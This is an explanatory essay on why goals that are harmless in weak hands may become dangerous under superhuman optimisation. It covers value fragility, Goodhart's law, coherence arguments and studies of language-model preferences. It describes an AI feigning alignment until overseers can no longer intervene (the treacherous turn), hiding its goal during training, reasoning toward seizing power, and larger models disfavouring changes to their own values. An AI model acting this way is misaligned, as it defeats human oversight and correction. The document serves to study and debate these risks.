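# Why values acceptable in human hands may become unacceptable under superhuman optimisation

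## What the question means: goals, power and acceptability

Whether people can live with someone else's goals may depend on how much power that person has to act on them. This is an old question in political thought and a practical one in artificial intelligence, where engineers choose goals for systems that may come to act far more effectively than any human. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of communication and control in machines and living things), gave an early statement of the worry in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He thought people had got by with a partial view of their own purposes because they lacked the technical means to act on it fully. "Human impotence", he wrote, had so far "shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly".

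Two pages before this remark, Wiener gives a reason why misplaced intentions did limited harm in human hands. People who get what they want usually do so through feedback. They compare their progress with what they expected at that stage, and adjust. In this process "the feedback goes through us", and there is time to turn back. If the feedback sits inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, the chance to turn back is gone. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) leaves this out and attributes the limited harm only to people's limited reach.

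Wiener illustrates this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a talisman for £200 and receive it as compensation from the factory where their son has just died. The wish was modest, but it led to harm because the talisman granted it in one step, so the parents had no chance to withdraw it after seeing how they would get the money.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, had already made the argument with a more ordinary example. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The machine need not be cleverer than the owner, only faster than the owner can follow. An off switch is not enough, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with ataxia,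 whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because the brain receives no signals about where the limbs are.

### Goals, optimisers and power

Limited reach and correction along the way are separate protections, and a goal can lose one while keeping the other. The following terms help to tell them apart. A *goal*, or value, is what an agent tries to bring about or respect. An *optimiser* is anything that searches among options for those that score well by some goal, such as a person choosing a flat, a ministry drafting a budget or an AI system planning a delivery route. The *option set* is everything the optimiser can do or reach. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what someone really wants, such as exam marks for learning.

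*Power* is harder to pin down. Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), proposed a measure that works backwards from results. Rank all possible outcomes by the optimiser's own preferences, and count how many are at least as good as the one it achieved. Then:

power in bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

An optimiser that hits a one-in-a-million target has exerted about 20 bits of optimisation power, and one that hits a one-in-a-trillion target has exerted about 40. A commenter objected that wealth and political power also let people reach unlikely targets, so the measure does not isolate intelligence. That does not matter for this question, because power that comes from wealth may harm other people as much as power that comes from intelligence.

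*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) starts from a different idea, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. It first approximates power by working out the best result the agent could get for each of many possible goals from its current position, then averaging those results. The paper then refines this measure to remove some technical problems. This approach lets us describe an agent's power without mentioning what it wants, which we need to do to ask what happens to a fixed goal as power grows.

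Both measures treat other people's resistance as part of the environment, but it is better to consider it separately. Power here therefore has three components: how large the option set is, how well the optimiser searches it, and how little others can do to stop the search or its results. Search quality matters even where the option set barely changes. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, points out that a change in circumstances too small to matter in ordinary cases may matter a great deal to a capable optimiser, which can notice and exploit it.

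### Acceptable to whom, and in whose hands?

Research on hazardous technology has long failed to find a fixed level of acceptable risk. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, told the US nuclear regulator that no all-purpose number could express acceptable risk for a society, because the answer depends on the alternatives, values and beliefs under consideration. Fischhoff (1994) explained in *Acceptable Risk* that people choose courses of action that carry risks, rather than accepting risks in isolation. A driver accepts the danger of overtaking to get past a slow car, but may put off a trip home until the bars have closed and the drunks are off the road. None of these risks need be acceptable "in any absolute sense".

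The same is true of goals, though Fischhoff was writing about technologies. Whether a goal is acceptable depends on the optimiser pursuing it, the setting and the people who judge the result. A goal is acceptable when the people affected could reasonably live with what they should expect. This standard is looser than the one Fischhoff wanted for technologies, which requires benefits to outweigh risks for every member of society. Few political programmes would meet his standard, but it protects minorities who could be miserable even when the total benefit across a population looks excellent.

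Whether a goal is acceptable can depend on circumstances, even when the goal and whoever holds it stay the same. Wiener argued that the injunction to be fruitful and multiply was sound advice when food was scarce and many infants died, but that better medicine had made it a cause of overpopulation, which he considered the most serious danger of the time. His forecast has not held up well. Birth rates fell across most of the world in the following decades, partly because families noticed the new conditions and had fewer children, so ordinary feedback corrected a maxim that no longer fit.

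### Three ways in which power can matter

More power makes more options available, and one of the new options may achieve a goal better than any of the old ones. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), calls this "more possibilities, more problems". Its example is an AI system whose goal is to produce smiles. While the system is weak, it can produce them only by doing its work well, but once it is more powerful it can administer heroin or stretch faces with steel fingers.

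Let *U* be the score the optimiser maximises and *V* the value of the outcome to the people affected, with *V* = 0 if nobody had ever used the optimiser. Let *a* be the option with the highest *U* in a narrow set, and *b* the option with the highest *U* in a wider set that contains the narrow one. Then *U*(*b*) is at least as high as *U*(*a*), since *a* is still available. But this doesn't constrain *V*, so *V*(*a*) can be positive while *V*(*b*) is negative. Pursuing the same goal more successfully, as measured by *U*, would then turn a benefit into a harm.

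When human correction is lost, the harmful option may have been within reach from the start, and the optimiser avoided it because someone would have objected. Arbital treats the extreme version, the "treacherous turn", as a separate problem: a system predicts that its programmers would alter its goal if they saw what it favoured, so it behaves as they would like until they can no longer interfere. If the only problem is that new options appear, the system and its programmers both expect early on that its current plan will turn out well by human standards, whereas before a treacherous turn only the programmers expect this. Correction can also fail without deception, as in Wiener's bottle factory, because the machine acts too fast for people to intervene.

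Power may change what its holder wants. A ruler whom nobody contradicts for twenty years may come to enjoy things they would once have found repellent. This is serious, but it is a different problem, because the goal itself has changed. Whether the same goal can be acceptable when its holder is weak and unacceptable when its holder is powerful is mainly a question about gaining new options and losing correction from others.

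### "Reduce reported crime" at three levels of power

Suppose a mayor wants to reduce reported crime. The mayor has a short list of options, such as paying for patrols, lighting dark streets, funding a youth programme or getting emergency calls answered faster. Even a mayor has a few options that lower the number without helping residents. Officers can log burglaries as lost property, or make filing a complaint so tedious that victims give up. But a mayor who relies on these has to contend with newspapers, insurers with their own burglary figures, judges, an opposition on the council and eventually an election. So the surest way to bring the number down and keep it down is largely to make the city safer, which is why residents can accept this goal and many would vote for it.

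An unchecked ruler given the same goal, word for word, could impose a permanent curfew, detain young men en masse and pay a network of informers. The ruler could also close the offices that take complaints, or treat a complaint as slander against the state. Some of these measures reduce crime and some reduce only the reports, and the goal gives no reason to prefer one kind to the other. The courts, the press and elections no longer restrain the ruler. The one remaining check is that the ruler needs thousands of officers to carry out the orders, and officers get tired, take bribes and warn their relatives.

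A superhuman planner with machines of its own does not need the officers. It could watch every room and confine each offender the day before the offence. It could persuade each victim that nothing had happened, or put a sedative in the water supply. An empty city has no reported crime, so no inhabited city can do better by this goal. Human cooperation is no longer a check on the plan, and time may not be one either. If the plan takes only a week, the residents are in the same position as the bottle manufacturer, but they could lose more than a factory.

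The main problem with the goal "reduce reported crime" is that it omits other things residents want, such as going out at night and staying alive. Measuring actual crime accurately would rule out the fraudulent options, but not the curfew, the preventive confinement or the empty city, all of which reduce actual crime. The mayor's goal had the same omissions, but voters, judges and limited means kept the mayor from sacrificing what it left out. This does not establish value fragility, the much stronger claim that even a slight error in a whole system of values would lose nearly everything of value under intense enough optimisation. The example uses a crude goal, and it is easier to show that a crude goal fails than that a nearly correct system of values would.

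### Robustness to scale

Engineers face the same question as a design requirement. In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) asks that a proposal for an AI system keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the system's capabilities change, and he divides this into three requirements.

*Robustness to scaling up* means that a system's safety does not depend on its being weak. We can check for it by asking what would happen if the system actually maximised whatever it optimises for. One possible failure is that the system, like the superhuman planner, finds a disastrous way of doing its task that nobody had thought of. Another occurs when designers add restrictions so that the best remaining way to score well has a side effect they like, and a stronger system finds a way round the restrictions. In the mayor's city, safety is the side effect, and the courts and newspapers are the restrictions.

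*Robustness to relative scale* means that a system's safety does not depend on its parts being about equally strong. If one part proposes plans and another checks them for faults, strengthening only the proposer yields plans that exploit the checker's blind spots. A commenter on the essay doubted that this requirement is as fundamental as the others, since parts trained together should grow stronger together. That is a fair point about a single system, but it is less reassuring when the checker is a regulator or an electorate, which does not become faster just because the AI does.

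*Robustness to scaling down* is the converse requirement that a system's safety not depend on its being very capable. Garrabrant imagines a system that acts only on what it predicts people would approve of. This works as intended if the predictions are perfect, but if they are poor, the errors multiply as the system builds predictions of people on top of one another, and it may end up optimising for something close to random. So a less powerful system with the same goal is not necessarily safer.

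Garrabrant does not treat robustness as compulsory. It is hard to achieve, and builders may have to rely on systems that lack it and take care not to push them too far. They should at least know that they are relying on such systems.

### Was the goal bad all along?

Another way to describe all this is that a goal that turns monstrous with power was always defective, and power only reveals the defect. Yudkowsky argues this about machines in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016). His proposal, also called the *Omni Test*, is to suppose that an AI system suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome at will. If the result would be bad, its designers have written a program that in some sense "wanted" to hurt them and was held back only by ignorance and incapacity, and he asks why anyone would write that program. He adds a comparison. If NASA found that an alignment of four planets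 would make its code crash and blow up a rocket's engines, it would consider this a major bug even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years.

This is correct as a point about rankings. The goal "reduce reported crime" already ranked the empty city highest when the mayor held it, and the ranking did not change afterwards. The burglaries filed as lost property under the mayor were an early symptom of the problem with that ranking.

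The test is also less demanding than it first looks, because a system passes if it fails safely. For instance, it might pause whenever it gains a capability that its programmers have not yet approved, or choose only among kinds of plan that people have already allowed. Its goal can leave a great deal out, and need not have only good consequences at unlimited power, provided the system does not go beyond what people have vetted. The proposal also keeps outside precautions, such as cutting off a system's means of communication, as a backup in case the design is wrong.

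The two descriptions disagree less about the facts than about what to repair. If the goal was defective all along, the remedy is a better goal. If a goal's acceptability depends on how much power its holder has relative to other people, one can also limit that power or strengthen the people who might object. For machines, there is a good argument for starting with the goal, since designers can rewrite it before they switch the machine on. Applied to people, however, "defective" describes nearly every goal anyone has held, including many that benefited others, so it no longer distinguishes a mayor from a tyrant. A city also can't rewrite its mayor's goals, but it can change the powers of the office and the independence of its courts.

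## The argument that slightly wrong values fail under extreme optimisation

The value fragility argument claims that even nearly right values, not only crude goals such as reducing reported crime, are unacceptable in a powerful optimiser.

1. *Difference.* The values that guide a powerful optimiser will differ at least slightly from those of the people affected.
2. *Intensity.* A sufficiently capable agent will optimise intensely for whatever it values.
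3. *Fragility.* A future optimised intensely for one value system is worth little by the standards of another that differs from it slightly.
4. *Conclusion.* A slightly wrong goal is therefore unacceptable in a powerful optimiser.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that nobody else has enough power to stop the optimiser once it starts.

### Where the argument comes from

The usual source for this argument is Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky claimed that the future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it was directed by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are the standards by which people revise their morals.) To support this, he imagined minds with nearly all human values but one component missing. A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end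 of time. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has helped a friend without helping anyone. A mind that places no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky said he did not know whether this was possible.

Yudkowsky argues that intelligence doesn't require boredom, so even a very intelligent being might not find endless repetition pointless. An efficient agent explores for a while to learn which options are good, then repeats the best one it has found. Evolution happened to give people a taste for novelty for its own sake, and a mind without that taste would have no reason to acquire it.

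These examples support less than the fragility premise requires. Each deletes a whole component, and Yudkowsky wrote that "not every single blow will shatter all value", so they show at most that some omissions would ruin the future. He has made the stronger claim elsewhere. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), quotes him as saying that if you took an exact specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of what an AI made from it would fall rapidly.

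Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, made their case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In an online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they return to the mind that lacks only a preference for novelty. They don't expect anyone to build such a mind, because engineers who could install every other human value could almost surely stop the system before they had finished. They use the example to show that an agent may share most human desires and still cause a catastrophe once it can get exactly what it wants and exclude people from the decision.

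The supplement is mainly an answer to the hope that an AI system might care about people only a little and spend a billionth of the universe's resources on them, which would still be a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that caring a little could mean either giving the whole of human values a low weight or having a distorted version of them. In the first case, the system would give those values their share once its other preferences were satisfied. In the second, no amount of resources would supply what was missing.

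Proponents of this argument give the example of a system that picks up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them. The system's other preferences would also interfere, much as people who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children.

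Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that designers would not have to list every human desire and give each the right weight. Designers could in principle build a system that aims at whatever people are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that present training methods can achieve this, and they consider it more important that a system let people correct their mistakes. Their argument therefore counts most heavily against a system whose slightly wrong values nobody can change. It counts less against a slightly wrong system that accepts correction, though they think this property is hard to preserve as capabilities grow.

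### Fragility, reflection and intensity

Value fragility is the claim that optimising the world for slightly wrong values would be disastrous. It is easily confused with a claim about reflection, the process by which people would revise their values given more time, information and thought. Reflection could bring nearly everyone to the same values even if a slight departure from those values would be disastrous. It could also leave people with lasting or even wider differences while each found the other's ideal world rather good. Ordinary people have reason to dread each other's utopias only if their values would still differ after reflection and those differences would make one person's ideal world bad by another's standards.

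The intensity premise is a forecast about how agents will behave, and value fragility could be true even if no agent ever optimised that hard. Intensity matters less when the values being compared are very different. In the standard example of a worthless goal, an AI system tries to make as many paperclips as possible. A system that pursued this goal only half-heartedly would still do little for human happiness, so the two goals lead to different outcomes even without extreme optimisation.

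Suppose developers train a system to be helpful, harmless and honest, but it learns a slightly odd version of each idea. It may behave almost exactly as they intended while it is drafting letters and checking code. Its odd values would do serious harm only if something caused what it favours to diverge from what its developers would favour.

Carlsmith sketches how intense optimisation could break that link. Two similar value systems may rank the options in a small, familiar range in much the same way. A powerful optimiser searches harder over a far larger range, where the rankings may no longer agree. If the rankings are completely unrelated there, we should expect the outcome that scores highest by the slightly wrong values to be about as good, by the right ones, as an outcome picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter has no value to anyone. Carlsmith does not consider this argument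 airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the rankings diverge. The mathematics of over-optimised proxies provides one for some cases.

Fragility would also affect how much an AI system valued a future that people controlled. If a small difference in values makes the system's ideal future worthless to people, the ideal human future may be just as worthless to the system. It would then have a strong reason to try to take control even if it would probably fail, whereas a system that valued a human-run world almost as highly as its own ideal would have little to gain. But an AI system could have a reason to seize power even if value weren't fragile. If it could take over without risk, a gain of one per cent by its own standards would be enough, and this could apply even to a system with admirable values. So fragility matters less for whether a system has any reason to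 take over than for how bad a takeover would be and how much risk the system would accept to achieve one.

### Does the argument apply to people?

This reasoning applies to humans as well as machines. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences that have no connection to reality. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of futures that have lost all value. If the friends still held these views after reflection, a future optimised for their values would be as worthless to Yudkowsky as one full of paperclips. Utilitarians who want to fill the universe with pleasure might likewise split into groups with very slightly different definitions of the best pleasure, and each group would regard the others' universe as a waste. Selfishness makes the problem worse, because each person wants good things for themselves.

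People share bodies, genes and much of their upbringing, so their values probably differ less from each other's than from an AI system's. That helps only if the argument fails for small enough differences, and Carlsmith notes that its usual form sets no such threshold. Another hope is that people's values would converge on reflection, which Carlsmith calls a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

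Yudkowsky argues that an AI's false beliefs lead to failed predictions, which tend to correct them, but that nothing similar corrects its values. An AI trying to make its goals consistent can therefore settle on any of a great many sets of goals. Carlsmith asks why this should be true of AI systems and not of people, who also have tangled motives that they sort out as they go along.

Taken to its limit, the argument implies that people should trust nobody else with the future, nor even their own later selves, since ordinary experiences such as reading a book or falling in love might alter their values slightly. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create a far better future than a paperclip-maximising AI would. He also suggests that if small differences between people turn out to matter less than the argument implies, we may learn something about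 how much small differences matter in AI.

That is a sensible use of the human case. Like Yudkowsky's omnipotence test, the argument sets a standard that perhaps no human would meet, so we can't use it to decide whom to trust with a city. It is more relevant to AI systems, if developers build one that nobody can stop.

### When people's own values misfire

People could also go wrong with an AI system that does what they ask. Machine-learning systems often fail under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those in training. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be immune. AI systems might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. Their values might then "no longer apply or give essentially random answers".

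For instance, most people have workable ideas about how to divide an inheritance among three children. Those ideas offer little help if one heir has made ten thousand copies of herself and each copy asks for a share.

Dai describes two other ways a helpful system could do damage. It could offer pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist, such as far stronger versions of today's addictive games and social media. It could also produce mistaken but extremely persuasive moral arguments, perhaps because someone sincerely asked for help thinking a question through. A system trying to find out what people most want might in effect be searching for situations in which their judgement fails.

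Value fragility concerns two value systems that each yield definite answers. Dai worries that even a single person's values may not yield reliable answers outside familiar conditions. If so, in strange enough circumstances, human values may not define a fixed target for an AI system to narrowly miss.

Speed is a large part of the danger. Families had decades to adjust to falling infant mortality, but people who gained great power within a few weeks would have no time to test their ideas on a small scale. Dai supports this worry with an analogy to machine learning but no measurements, so how badly human values would fail remains unknown.

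### How slight is a slight difference?

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, made the best-known criticism of the fragility premise in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She notes that Yudkowsky's examples all set one component of value to zero. That is a strange test of fragility, because it shows little about the effects of smaller errors. Human faces would also count as fragile by this test, since a face without a nose no longer looks normal. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. Similarly, a person writing down human values might forget boredom, but a system that learned values from many examples would be more likely to get everything slightly wrong than to omit one value.

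Grace also doubts that errors of this kind would be disastrous. She says she doesn't know how to describe a value system that is catastrophic yet close enough to human values that an AI system would end up with it after a lot of training. She asks whether it would be a moral disaster if the system valued satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy.

The comparison with faces has a weakness, because an image generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimiser looks for whatever scores highest. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they often get noise and meaningless patterns, even though the network recognises ordinary photographs well. A system with a good grasp of ordinary human lives might likewise give its highest score to something grotesque. This analogy may also mislead, because those researchers keep the network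 fixed while they search, but an AI system that kept learning could revise its scores as it met stranger options.

In another argument, Grace accepts that an AI system's values will differ from ours but denies that this has to matter. Human values, she says, cover a range. People would probably still differ after any amount of reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on chance events along the way. A future run by an AI system whose values fell within that range would be no worse, in expectation, than one run by some other human. You might still lose a great deal compared with a future run on your own values, but you would have that problem without AI.

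Grace makes an exception for a system that learns to hide its real goal during training. Such a system could have almost any goal, so behaviour close to what its trainers wanted would be very weak evidence of what that goal is.

Some of this dispute arises because nobody has said what counts as a slight difference. Let *u*(*x*) be how good an option *x* really is, and let *u*′(*x*) be the score that slightly wrong values give it. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε on any option the optimiser can reach. Let *x*\* be the option that is really best, and *x*′ the option with the highest score. Then:

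*u*(*x*′) ≥ *u*′(*x*′) − ε ≥ *u*′(*x*\*) − ε ≥ *u*(*x*\*) − 2ε

Choosing by the wrong values therefore loses at most 2ε, however intense the optimisation. Suppose instead that *u* and *u*′ agree to within ε on every option anyone has tried, but *u*′ vastly overrates one untried option. An optimiser that can reach this option will choose it, and there is no limit to how bad it might be. Someone who had compared the two value systems only on familiar cases would have called this difference slight too.

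The damage also depends on whether people can correct the error. A mistake in the goals of a single unstoppable optimiser might last for ever, while the same mistake in a system that people can retrain might cause one bad year. Much then depends on whether people correct AI systems faster than those systems gain influence. Fragility is therefore a measure of sensitivity to error, and it has no definite value until someone specifies the type of error and the circumstances.

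People also disagree because they want different kinds of assurance. A forecaster may reasonably expect AI systems to learn human values about as well as they have learned other complicated things. Someone who has to approve a system before its release may want more, just as a drug regulator wants more than evidence that similar drugs have mostly been safe. Grace's arguments support the forecast fairly well, but they do not provide a way to check a particular system.

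### Do capable agents become maximisers?

The main theoretical support for the intensity premise comes from coherence theorems. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. If it has an apple, it will pay a penny to exchange it for a cherry, another to exchange the cherry for a banana, and a third to exchange the banana for the original apple. It is then back where it started, but three pence poorer. The theorems show, under certain assumptions, that an agent which avoids all such losses will choose as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Some writers infer that a capable agent would notice its inconsistencies and remove them until it became a maximiser.

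There are good reasons to doubt this. The theorems constrain how an agent's choices fit together, but a consistent agent may still have a utility function that is easy to satisfy, or one that concerns only the near future. Grace points out that someone whose main aim is to win the timed chess game they are playing shouldn't spend the time acquiring resources to invest in better chess.

Attempts to become more consistent may also fail. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, considers bananas and oranges equal, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict in how it ranks oranges and pears, and decides to treat them as equal, but its preferences are still circular. She thinks most repairs would probably do better than this one, but we can't predict from a general pressure towards consistency where a particular system will end up, or how soon.

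Perfect maximisation is too hard to compute, so every real agent only approximates it. Grace calls systems that push towards a goal without being true maximisers *pseudo-agents*, and places them on a rough scale, with a thermostat near one end and, near the other, a machine that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the owner's culture and building a mining empire. People fall somewhere in between. A robot could tidy a house reliably using a huge collection of reflexes, and nothing in its design would lead it to look for strange new ways to make houses tidy.

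Buyers like systems that can take an objective and work out how to achieve it, which gives companies a reason to build more goal-directed ones. But if near-maximisers tend to do terrible things whenever their goals are slightly wrong, they will also cause smaller problems for their owners, so buyers will prefer less goal-directed systems. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unexpected means. Grace expects the market to settle on more goal-directedness than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyers, but she sees no reason for it to go to the extreme.

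In one future she imagined in 2022, buyers mostly wanted tools that turned one kind of text or image into another, and had little use for agents. Developers have since put great effort into agents that plan and act on their own. This weakens her case that companies might avoid goal-directed systems altogether, but an agent that carries out long tasks does not necessarily pursue any goal without limit.

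Development may also select against fanatical maximisers, systems that would sacrifice anything for a slightly higher score. Seizing control of the world benefits such a system only if it succeeds completely. If it tries and fails, or merely injures a few people in the attempt, its developers would probably shut it down. A more easily satisfied system would do its job, accept upgrades and receive more resources. Over many rounds of development, the surviving systems might acquire a general aversion to drastic action that persisted even when such action became feasible.

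This argument works only if developers notice bad behaviour and punish it. This kind of selection doesn't remove systems whose harm looks accidental. A company that profits from its system's misconduct may choose not to look closely, and an army may reward destruction. The argument also assumes that AI systems gain power gradually. If a system went from harmless to unstoppable in one step, developers would have no failed attempts to learn from.

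### Do language models have consistent values?

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems become more like maximisers as they become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 23 language models of different sizes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model many pairs of these and asked which outcome it would prefer, swapping the order to remove any bias towards the first or second option.

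To summarise the answers, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allowed for some inconsistency. The probability that a model chooses outcome *x* over outcome *y* is then:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the gap between the averages, relative to the noise, into a probability. If the fitted numbers predict a model's choices well, a single ranking describes its preferences well.

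The fit improved steadily with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a circle like the one with the apples, compared with a quarter if a model chose at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

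Larger models ranked futures lower if their own values had changed a great deal in them. This is unwelcome for anyone hoping to correct such systems later, although Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that present models resist such changes. Other results look less like fanaticism. Larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by coercion. When the researchers varied quantities, utility usually rose with the logarithm of the amount, so going from 10 units to 100 added as much as going from 100 to 1,000. An agent with this kind of utility always prefers more, but values each additional unit less.

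In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) question whether these rankings amount to values. They argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of answers is too easy a test, because real values should carry over to new cases. For example, a model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They used a language model to turn each outcome from the earlier study into a "ladder" of seven versions, from least to most attractive. A ladder might run from a treatment that dulls a patient's pain for an hour to one that cures it. After human and automated checks, they kept 100 ladders. Each tested model then chose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A ladder passed against an alternative if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The table gives the share of passes for three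 sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason before answering.

| GPT-5.4 version | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model in this family was less consistent than the middle one in both conditions. Reasoning made every model more consistent, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it.

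The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge, because one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. Seven different win rates in random order would pass only about once in 5,000 attempts, so even a 25% pass rate suggests that the models respond to improvements. But a model that always chose the ladder's outcome, no matter how good or bad the version was, would also pass. The pass rates therefore do not directly measure how consistent a model's values are.

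The original finding has held up in newer models tested with the original method. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) covers seven models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject. This is compatible with the failures on the ladders, because predicting more choices among the same outcomes is easier than predicting how a model will respond to altered ones. The paper's subtitle reports a "utility-behavior gap", so a stable ranking on a questionnaire may be a poor guide to what a model will work for.

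Language models show a different inconsistency when they answer numerical questions. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another, they should be willing to pay £10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' answers did not fit this pattern, and the researchers concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. These were judgements about someone else's preferences, so they don't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent. But the inconsistency is still a problem for anyone who wants an AI system to work out a person's utility function and act on it.

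Even if a model's preferences were perfectly consistent, that would not confirm the premise that capable systems optimise intensely. Someone can rank every dish on a menu without contradiction, order their favourite and be satisfied. Similarly, a model asked which painting it would save from a fire only has to pick the one it ranks highest from a short list. To test the premise, researchers would have to give capable systems chances to gain more options or resources at other people's expense, and see how far they went.

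## How a useful measure fails when it is pushed hard

The fragility argument needs an account of when and why two rankings that match on familiar options diverge on unfamiliar ones. The best-developed account concerns proxies and began in monetary policy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about Britain's management of the money supply, observed that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

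In either wording, the law is a proverb. It doesn't specify how much pressure a measure can take, and it covers two different outcomes. A school that drills its pupils for an exam may find that more drilling no longer teaches them anything, or that they know less than before because drilling has replaced lessons. Researchers have since worked out some of the conditions under which each outcome occurs.

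### Four ways a proxy can fail

In his online post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant distinguished four ways a useful measure can fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then gave simple mathematical models of them. A basketball coach who picks players by height could run into all four.

*Regressional* failure happens because selecting for a proxy also selects for things other than the goal that raise the proxy. Height helps in basketball, but the best player may be six foot three, and a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably be worse. A coach who recruits the tallest people will get players who are better than average, but not as good as their height suggests.

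*Extremal* failure happens when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Height helps in basketball, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11 in, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The true relationship may always have been more complicated than the rule people fitted to ordinary cases. Or a different process may take over at the extreme, as when wind too strong for a gauge makes it read too low.

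*Causal* failure happens when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. The coach could issue shoes with thick soles, and a teacher could alter the marks. Even people who understand a system well can fail this way. A planner with an accurate model of wind speeds might build so many windmills that they slow the wind.

*Adversarial* failure involves another party with different aims. Aspiring players, for example, may lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and that people began breeding cobras to collect it.

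*Embedded Agency* treats regressional failure as the easiest to handle, because anyone who knows how noisy a proxy is can mark down its high scores accordingly. This correction prevents disappointment, but if the errors are well-behaved, it doesn't change which option ranks first. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, since data from ordinary cases may contain no sign of it.

### Choosing the best of a million

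A small model shows how much an optimiser can still achieve with a noisy measure. Let *G* be how well an option serves the real goal, ξ the error in measuring it, and *M* = *G* + ξ the resulting score. The optimiser picks the option with the highest score from a set. Suppose *G* and ξ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

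For normal variables like these, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the goal accounts for a fixed share of the score:

E[*G* given *M* = *m*] = *m* × Var(*G*) ÷ (Var(*G*) + Var(ξ))

The goal and the noise both have variance 1, so on average each contributes half of the winning score. The highest of 10 scores averages about 2.2, with an expected goal value of about 1.1. The highest of a million scores averages about 6.9, with an expected goal value of about 3.4. Choosing by the goal itself would give 1.5 and 4.9. The noise therefore removes about 30% of the possible gain, but searching more options always increases the expected goal value.

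Now suppose only the error changes. A fault in the records gives one option in a thousand an enormous random bonus, unrelated to how good the option is. The other 999 have the same errors as before.

| Options searched | Expected goal, normal errors | Expected goal, one option in 1,000 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

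A list of a hundred options has roughly a one-in-ten chance of containing a faulty one, so someone who tried this measure on short lists would have found it excellent. A list of ten thousand almost certainly contains several faulty options, and the one with the largest bonus wins. Since the bonus has nothing to do with the goal, the winner is on average no better than an option picked at random.

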